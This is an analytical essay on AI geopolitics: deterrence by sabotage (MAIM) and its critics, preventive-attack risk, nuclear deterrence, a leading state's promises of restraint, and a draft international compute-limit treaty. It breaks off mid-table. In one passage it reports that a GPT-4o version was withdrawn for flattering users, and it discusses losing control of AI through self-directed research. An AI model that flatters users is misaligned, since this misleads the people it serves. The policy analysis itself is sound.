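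Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present much of this as a description. In their view, states already have the means to spy on and cripple each other's AI projects, and will have a growing motive to do so. They propose making the resulting stand-off safer. States would discuss which developments would provoke them to act, and agree on an escalation ladder that starts with minor disruption and gives the other side a chance to back down. They would build data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them in ways that might look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and gradually add inspections and other verification.

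Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the original paper did not separate its prediction from its recommendation. A defender of the paper conceded in a comment on their article that it could have been clearer. The distinction matters because Hendrycks and Khoja answer several objections by saying that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This fairly defends the prediction, since states may attack each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it. The recommendation needs a further argument that the added measures would make such attacks rarer or less harmful.

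### When a lead becomes a threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would necessarily dominate the rest. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States, and neither country had made a sudden leap. A trailing state might also steal the leader's model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Even a brilliant discovery would take time to test and manufacture, so no state would gain absolute power in a single moment.

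Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a small lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. A six-month lead would make the leader's systems about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's if AI capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

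This explains how a six-month lead could become dangerous, but not how likely that is. Deterrence also depends on what governments believe, and for now the evidence on that is against MAIM. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A government that thinks this way has little reason to threaten American data centres. But the fear of losing control does not depend on who is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a recursion would alarm even the allies of the state that attempted it.

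### Seeing the danger in time

A state can only respond to a bid for dominance it has noticed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could observe each other well enough. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Analysts would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and might understand a breakthrough too late to respond. More spying could itself raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a laboratory can usually steal from it too.

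Arnold is concerned that a government might miss a real bid, or might see a stockpile of chips meant for an ordinary cloud service and attack. The higher the stakes, the more false alarms a government will accept. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival's bid succeeded, and 20 through retaliation and lost trade if it attacked the project. If the attack were sure to work, the state would do better to attack as soon as it put the chance of a real bid above 20 per cent. Out of every five attacks made at that threshold, four would hit a project that was no threat. Each side also knows that the other may reason like this, which gives both a motive to strike first.

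Observation would be easier with a clear red line. Hendrycks has suggested recursion itself, with thousands of AI systems doing AI research by themselves. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this is about as late as a state could react. A developer could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. This may already be happening without any intent to evade a red line. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the central role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of recursion. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, so a foreign intelligence service would struggle to judge how close a developer is to the line.

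Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence requires a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no state has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid.

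An ambiguous threat probably works better for deterring attacks on a power grid than for deterring AI research. A blackout is sudden and visible to everyone, so an attacker knows it will face whatever response the United States chooses. But a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually, and outsiders may not know when human researchers stopped making the decisions. If the threat is ambiguous, both sides could honestly disagree about whether anything had happened that called for a response.

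Under MAIM, states that cannot see enough of a rival's AI project are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to see violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. Espionage can partly solve the problem. Coe and Vaynman showed for other weapons that a state does not need inspectors if its own spies and satellites reveal enough. But this works best for large physical objects. Abecassis therefore recommends moving the red line to an earlier stage, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of the benefits of AI, and the red line would in effect become a limit on compute.

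### What sabotage could achieve

Even a state that saw a bid in time might only be able to slow it down. Developers can go back to an earlier saved copy of a model, rebuild damaged facilities or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them down. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could put its data centres underground or spread a model's training over many sites.

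Hendrycks and Khoja think building these defences would take so much time and effort that a state would fall behind. They are probably right about the near term, because the largest training runs depend on a few enormous sites.

The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a state even if sabotage works well. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. A threat only to destroy the project therefore gives a state little reason not to pursue it.

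Suppose a successful AI project is worth 100 to a state, attempting it reduces the payoff by 5 whether or not it succeeds, and holding back is worth nothing. If s is the chance that a rival's sabotage defeats the project, the state goes ahead when 100(1 − s) is greater than 5. The threat of sabotage therefore deters the state only if sabotage would succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how this threshold falls when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

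| Condition | Sabotage deters a bid if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| The attempt costs 5, and holding back is worth nothing | 95% |
| The attempt costs 30, because the state has to protect its project | 70% |
| A failed bid also brings punishment that costs 50 | 63% |
| Holding back is worth 40, because the rival will hold back too | 55% |

The second row corresponds to one of Hendrycks and Khoja's answers. They say MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. If it refused all demands for transparency and hardened its data centres, it would also reveal its intentions. But protection makes sabotage less likely to succeed. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100, and hardening raises the cost of a bid from 5 to 30 but cuts the chance of successful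 sabotage from 97 to 60 per cent. The state would expect to lose 2 without hardening (100 × 0.03 − 5) and gain 10 with it (100 × 0.4 − 30), so it would make the bid only if it hardened its data centres.

The third row shows the option Abecassis fears states would turn to. If disrupting AI projects did not deter a rival, states could threaten targets unrelated to AI. MAIM would then change from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of a wider war. The last row is the most favourable in this example and requires no additional threats, but each state must believe that the other will hold back. An agreement would address this problem of assurance.

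### Whether a state would carry out the threat

Much of the argument about MAIM is over the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney list features of nuclear deterrence that they think AI lacks, including an obvious trigger, a known attacker and a near certainty that retaliation will succeed. Mazarr makes the more basic criticism that nuclear deterrence has been stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides stand ready to do so. In the earlier essay with Rehman and Mueller, Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs that it was about to pull ahead.

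Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are wrong to require a surviving arsenal and a known attacker, because MAIM relies on disrupting a dangerous project before completion, not on retaliating after an attack. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' charge that threats of sabotage are coercive, arguing that a bid for total dominance is the aggression and sabotage is self-defence.

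The reply answers the claim that MAIM must resemble MAD in every respect, but retaliation by the victim is still a problem. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and ask whether China would risk that to slow an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as an example of successful ambiguity. If it deters attacks on the power grid, it may well deter attacks on data centres too.

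A state that sabotages a rival's AI project anonymously is less likely to face retaliation, but the rival is also less likely to recognize the sabotage as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early disruption can show a rival it has crossed a line. The rival can only learn this if it knows who caused the disruption and why. Otherwise, it might blame a criminal group or a technical fault.

The number of targets is also in dispute. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's supporters are thinking of the few sites that can train the most advanced models. Both could be correct, since a state can set back one training run far more easily than it can destroy a rival's ability to start another.

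Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have studied the prior question of when leaders would want to attack. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from the theory of preventive war. The revised version uses four variables, which Clark (2025) sets out in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. For AI, the variables work roughly as follows.

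| Variable | What makes an attack more likely |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for good |
| How well an attack would work | AGI depends on a few vulnerable data centres |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a general war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger |

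The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up. It also falls if states disperse and protect their data centres. War would require all four variables to favour it at once, and leaders to be confident in some very uncertain forecasts. The revised version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

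Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the state that is behind to restrain the leader. One likely reason is that a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might be able to attack at little risk, while a state without it would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. Sabotage would then help a leader stay ahead. Covert sabotage may still be likely even if war is not, because it costs less and governments already practise it in other fields.

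Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the whole argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the state that might disrupt it:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will act and delay American development by at least six months.
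- If both happen, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of being correct as a prediction. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China causes a serious delay and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney acknowledges that they affect each other, since China is less likely to act if it expects a violent response. Still, someone can think each step is more likely than not and expect the argument as a whole to fail.

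### How much the states would still have to negotiate

MAIM's critics do not generally think an unrestrained race would be safer. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against every state's interests, including the likely winner's, because it raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. They accept that a state might have to race if its rival were certain to do so, but they think a state can influence its rival's choice. They would prefer states to do this through cooperation, possibly supplemented by carefully designed deterrence.

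Deterrence by sabotage would probably be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement. The deterrent depends on AI projects remaining large, visible and poorly protected, and all of that could change. If developers secured their networks but could not protect their buildings, a rival would lose its milder options first and might have to choose between missile strikes and doing nothing. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity.

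Several RAND researchers recommend the opposite. Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed and hardened data centres because they make an attack less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, without trying to limit the pace of progress. The disagreement depends on whether a state could gain overwhelming power in one leap. If it could not, hardening makes an attack less tempting and does its rivals little harm, but if it could, hardening removes their last means of stopping it. Weak security is a problem under either view because it exposes the most capable models to theft by terrorists and criminals.

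A proposal from 2026 would extend MAIM from two rivals to several states and combine it with earlier ideas for centralised international control. With more participants, it would be harder for one state to break out unopposed, but more governments could misread the evidence. If each state independently had a 5 per cent chance a year of launching a mistaken attack, the annual chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent with two states and 23 per cent with five.

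A government can do some of what MAIM requires by itself, such as spying on a rival's projects, preparing to disrupt them and announcing what would lead it to act. This might make a rival more cautious or delay a reckless project. But the government would need its rivals' agreement on what counts as a violation, how far each side may go in response, and what a state that complies will get in return. Few governments would leave their data centres exposed unless their rivals did the same.

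Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, and describe deterrence as a path to cooperation. States have little reason to open their data centres to inspectors now, and the prospect of sabotage might give them one, much as NATO's missiles gave Soviet negotiators something to bargain over. The threat could also enforce an agreement once it existed. But a rival might respond by hiding its projects, and Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could do so while promising massive retaliation for any attack. They do not think this would obviously be riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Even if the threat led both sides to accept limits, Delaney expects the arrangement to last only if each can verify what the other is doing, because otherwise both would be under pressure to cheat first.

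## Security without an agreement: a lead, nuclear forces and promises of restraint

A state that has no agreement with its rival, and doubts that threats of sabotage would restrain that rival, can still try to stay ahead in AI or rely on nuclear weapons to deter the worst that a stronger rival might do. If it is already ahead, it can promise not to threaten other states' survival, so that they have less reason to attack it. A government can start any of these on its own, but how much safety it gains depends on how its rival reacts.

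### The case for a lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case that democracies should stay ahead of China. One reason he gives, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), is that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He made this argument in a September 2026 essay, which also urged the American government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

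The other reason is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would be rational for each to keep pushing ahead and nothing would stop them. A country with a clear lead can use part of it for testing and safeguards. Amodei proposes to start with independent evaluators inside AI companies, add coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually coordinate globally. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

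The race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues partly supports this argument, because a state that is well ahead can be careful and still stay ahead. But a wide gap raises the risk if the rivalry is bitter.

The American lead is also small. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) took the release as a sign that the company was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. By Gan's formula, a leader six months ahead that halted for four months would lose more than half its lead. It would also have to make sure it spent the time on safety. Several American companies compete with each other, and one that paused alone would lose ground to the others, so Amodei's plan needs them to coordinate before the lead is of much use.

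Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it should lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not by itself bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, logistics and allies. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, it is unclear why the United States could count on controlling it. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A decisive lead would give China a strong motive to act before the United States achieved it, while a lead too small to threaten China would do little to protect the United States.

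A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson condemned fearmongering when asked about Amodei's essay, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had also written that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Official statements do not prove what Chinese leaders privately fear, but those leaders have grounds for suspicion. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI both to defend themselves and to weaken autocracies from within. The same models would serve both purposes, which is Jervis's problem of offensive and defensive arms that look alike.

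### Whether speed makes the transition safer

A state can try to stay ahead by going faster, and experts disagree about whether speed is itself dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, presents both sides.

Sarah Kreps, who with Fuhrmann catalogued attacks on nuclear programmes, argues that the greatest danger comes from the long period before AGI. States know that powerful AI is coming but cannot judge their rivals' capabilities or red lines, so they assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten it. AGI might then help governments forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so that they misread each other less often.

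This argument supports speed combined with openness, but not a secret lead. Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of training runs, and wants them to treat AGI as shared infrastructure.

The argument also depends on how much speed adds to the danger. Suppose the ambiguous period carries a 2 per cent chance of a major crisis each year. The chance of at least one crisis is then 33 per cent over 20 years, and shortening the period to 5 years reduces it to 10 per cent. But if haste raises the annual chance to 8 per cent, the chance over 5 years is 34 per cent, about the same as over 20 years at the slower pace.

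Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects speed to add a great deal of risk. In 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a new model back for many months, but by 2025 they gave outside testers days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. But avoidable faults still reached customers, and OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The companies were also years away from reliably keeping out skilled government hackers, so a country that hurried to build a lead might lose it to theft.

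Brundage also expects the speed of change to make governments more afraid. The superpowers had years to develop hotlines and settled doctrines, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information. Automated systems on both sides could also escalate a clash into what Brundage calls a flash war before anyone understood what was happening.

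Brundage's evidence of corner-cutting comes from companies, and it is less certain that governments would cut corners too. But Kreps's historical comparison is weaker. The early Cold War became safer after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments into setting up a hotline, and as both acquired forces that could survive an attack, not because nuclear technology reached its final form. AI has no obvious end point either, because once AGI existed, states would wonder who was closest to superintelligence.

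Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about timing. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) noted that AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies, and expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the trend lasted another year or two. With so little time left, telling rivals more could still reduce the ambiguity a good deal, whereas going faster would reduce it only a little.

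### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Amodei's June essay compares AI's effect on geopolitics to that of nuclear weapons. James Fearon, whose earlier work explains the commitment problem, argues in the RAND collection that AI is unlikely to undo the change nuclear weapons made, which was to let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this threat, a state with advanced AI would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon expects it to get neither.

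A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. If a rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.95 per cent for each. It could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, so it would have no good way to know whether its success rate was 99 or 99.95 per cent, and AI could not supply the missing test data.

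The defender can make the attacker's task harder at little cost. If it hides 100 launchers among 900 decoys that the attacker cannot distinguish from them, an attack on 300 of the 1,000 targets leaves about 70 launchers intact. Fearon cites work by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that identifying the real targets from so many sensor readings may be computationally intractable however good the AI is. States that feared AI would make submarines easy to find in the oceans could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

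Cyberattacks are a different kind of threat because a single successful attack on a command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon argues that states can isolate these systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes, which do not depend on a cipher that AI might break. Any disruption to communications would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered.

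A perfect defence seems even less likely. The attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also avoid missiles altogether. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

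A nuclear state can therefore fall behind in AI and still be too dangerous to invade. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, rather than to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one fighting for an advantage.

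This reduces the pressure to attack preventively and weakens the case for racing. In the four-year example of the commitment problem, a secure arsenal could serve the same purpose as a compute limit by keeping the declining state's chances in a later war high enough for it to accept peace.

Fearon's conclusion applies only to forces that can survive an attack, and keeping them survivable may require changes. If AI made current submarines or launchers easier to find, their owner would need time to adapt and might be vulnerable meanwhile. Some of the remedies are dangerous. A missile that needs no further contact after launch is harder to disrupt but impossible to recall, and bombs hidden in a rival's cities could cause a war if anyone found them. Fearon admits that AI able to control the minds of leaders or generals would defeat these precautions, but points out that nobody can plan around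 an AI with unlimited powers, and that no government could be trusted with one.

### Beliefs, smaller attacks and states without the bomb

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not agree. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the ability to carry out a disarming strike could attack to prevent it, and a government that trusted an AI system's forecast too much could attempt such a strike itself. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI. This is difficult for the United States, because much of what is said about AGI there comes from AI companies, which want to attract investors.

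Mueller still expects deterrence to prevent most major wars, as it has in the past, because leaders tend to avoid risks they can see. He worries more about small attacks, such as hacking a data centre, assassinating researchers or sabotaging a power supply, because few people would believe a threat to answer them with nuclear weapons. A milder threat would be easier to believe, but only if the victim could prove who was responsible. Retaliation in kind might not deter a state that is losing the race, since it could be glad to sacrifice its own AI projects to cripple a more valuable one.

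Nuclear weapons also do little against other harms. Fearon is more worried about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological weapons, or that spreads distrust until a society can no longer act together. A lead in AI could also help a state take territory that its nuclear rival did not consider vital. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that battlefield AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, but admits that a temporary advantage could matter.

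States without nuclear weapons or frontier AI are the most exposed. Military uses of AI that would fail against North Korea might work well against them. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh from opponents who had no nuclear deterrent. These states can look to a nuclear ally, but they face the same doubt that Schelling heard from Frenchmen about American promises. They can also make an invasion less likely to succeed by dispersing missiles on mobile launchers and using smarter mines. Some may conclude from North Korea's example that they need their own nuclear weapons. Kumari warns that these states would also have little say over AI if the United States and China treated it mainly as a contest between themselves.

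### Preparing to ride out the transition

Several RAND researchers want states to spend more on surviving attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller call their version AGI Rideout and base it on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

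Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely and keep up with it, while dispersing its own data centres, securing its infrastructure and training the public to cope with disruption. An attacker would then have to expect that its victim could recover and retaliate.

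Resilience may also be an economic advantage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes AI competition as partly a marathon to accumulate benefits, net of losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. As an invented example, suppose one country gains 10 a year from AI but has a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that loses it 60, so its expected gain is 4. A more careful country that gains only 8, but has a 2 per cent chance of the same accident, has a higher expected gain of 6.8.

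The main drawback of resilience is its cost, because a state pays for defences in advance whether or not anyone attacks, while a threat requires little spending unless the state has to carry it out. An attacker can also choose the weakest point, so protecting most of the system may achieve little. Private companies own most American data centres, and Mueller expects them to resist giving up efficiency for protection they do not think they need. Resilience still depends on fewer guesses than the alternatives, because backup power and spare capacity are useful whether the transition is slow or fast, and against accidents as well as enemies.

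### Promises by the leader

A state that is ahead can try to remove its rivals' motive for attacking. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to "trample" other countries (threaten their survival), even if AI gave it the power to do so.

In Patell and Guest's model, a leading state may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The leader first chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send. The rival then decides whether to launch a preventive war. If it does not, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing extra to a restrained one, and a preventive war would cost each side 10. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that could back up the leader's promise of restraint.

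| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Possible example | Would an aggressive leader keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models follow rules | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | No |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Only if the damage exceeds 100 |
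| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | AI chips held in another country | Only if the deposit exceeds 100 |

Sunk costs cannot show that a leading state is restrained, because an aggressive one has more to gain by avoiding a preventive war. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 10 to prevent such a war, but an aggressive leader would accept up to 110, because it would also get the chance to dominate. An aggressive leader will therefore accept any loss that a restrained one would. Installment costs have the same weakness. The other two can work because they penalize exploitation itself. They need not reveal which kind of state the leader is, since a large enough penalty would make even an aggressive one behave.

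It is hard to make the penalty large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments usually enforce promises by refusing later cooperation, which would matter less to a state that no longer needed their help. A deposit avoids both problems, and Patell and Guest suggest AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. An overwhelmingly powerful state might take them back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival.

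Any fixed penalty may also become too small. A deposit of 120 would restrain a state for which dominance was worth 100. If AI then made the economy much larger and raised the value of dominance to 500, the state could forfeit the deposit and still be much better off. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

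A leading state's intentions can also change after an election or as dominance comes within reach. This matters whenever the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government. Suppose a rival would lose 10 in a preventive war and 100 if the leader trampled it. Even if the rival was sure that the present government was restrained, it would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance (10/100) that the leader would turn aggressive before gaining the advantage.

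### Taking the option away

Instead of relying on penalties, a leader could make itself unable to dominate others. It might build AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, or that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest list several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can easily undo that training. Rivals would need to check every powerful system they knew about and be sure there were no secret ones. A model with these limits might still invent a dangerous technology or help build a successor without them. Permanent limits could make things worse, because developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

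The same idea could apply to weapons. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which would fire only after detecting an attack. But their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that enters a rival's airspace, would be harder to cheat because it depends only on the missile's location. Either way, the rival would need to know that these restricted weapons made up most of the arsenal and that no one had removed the locks. Another option is to disable important American assets automatically if the United States strikes first, but a false alarm could then cripple the country when it had not attacked.

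Some weaker measures need no new technology. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, tighten the rules on reporting covert action, and demand fuller reports on secret weapons derived from AI. The drafting would matter, since one past bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and so might have missed a brief attack by AI-enabled weapons. New rules could also alarm rivals, who might infer that such weapons were close.

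Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures combined could be enough to reassure a rival. That is plausible for a rival with moderate fears, but less so for one that expects the worst, because most of the near-term measures would fail together if an American government stopped respecting legal limits.

Promises of restraint don't have to be as convincing if the rival is unsure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. In the example above, a rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10 per cent. If it is sure that the United States will gain such an advantage, American promises have to bring its estimate of the chance of abuse below 10 per cent. If it instead sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it, the promises only have to bring that estimate below 40 per cent, because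 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promises only have to hold until then.

### Which policies a rival would find reassuring

Of these policies, a rival would find the pursuit of a lead most threatening. A state could use its lead to slow down safely or to dictate terms, and the rival cannot tell which it intends. Chip restrictions add to the threat because they weaken the rival directly.

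Nuclear forces useful only for retaliation are more reassuring, as Jervis's account implies, unless their owner also acquires the means to escape retaliation. Most resilience measures should cause little alarm. The main exception is hardened data centres, which are likely to alarm a rival that counts on being able to sabotage them.

A leading state's promise of restraint reassures a rival only to the extent that the state gives up something it could not easily take back. Unlike a speech, chips held abroad might qualify. The promise will be hardest to believe from a state that is racing to extend its lead because, as Mueller notes, foreign governments trust actions over words. A leading state could start to make its restraint believable by preserving its rivals' ability to retaliate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defenses in the ABM Treaty.

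## Whether limits on compute can be verified

A state could also reassure its rivals by limiting its compute, but only if they could check that it was keeping to the limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have written one of the most detailed plans for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

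### What MIRI's draft would limit

The draft would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. They would need permission for new runs above 10²² operations, but not for smaller ones.

To enforce these numbers, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to hand over a register of these clusters, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any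 factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

To get permission for a run, a developer would show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods from an approved list. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

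The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, since better methods would undermine a limit on operations. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in organisations that do similar work.

An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections, which are searches of suspected sites. The council would need consensus for its proactive decisions. If that rule covered challenge inspections, either government could block a search of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed action over its biological weapons.

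### Following one training run

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, larger clusters would take the following times.

| H100-equivalents | Power needed | Time to 10²⁴ operations (the draft's limit) | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3 years |
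| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 12 days |

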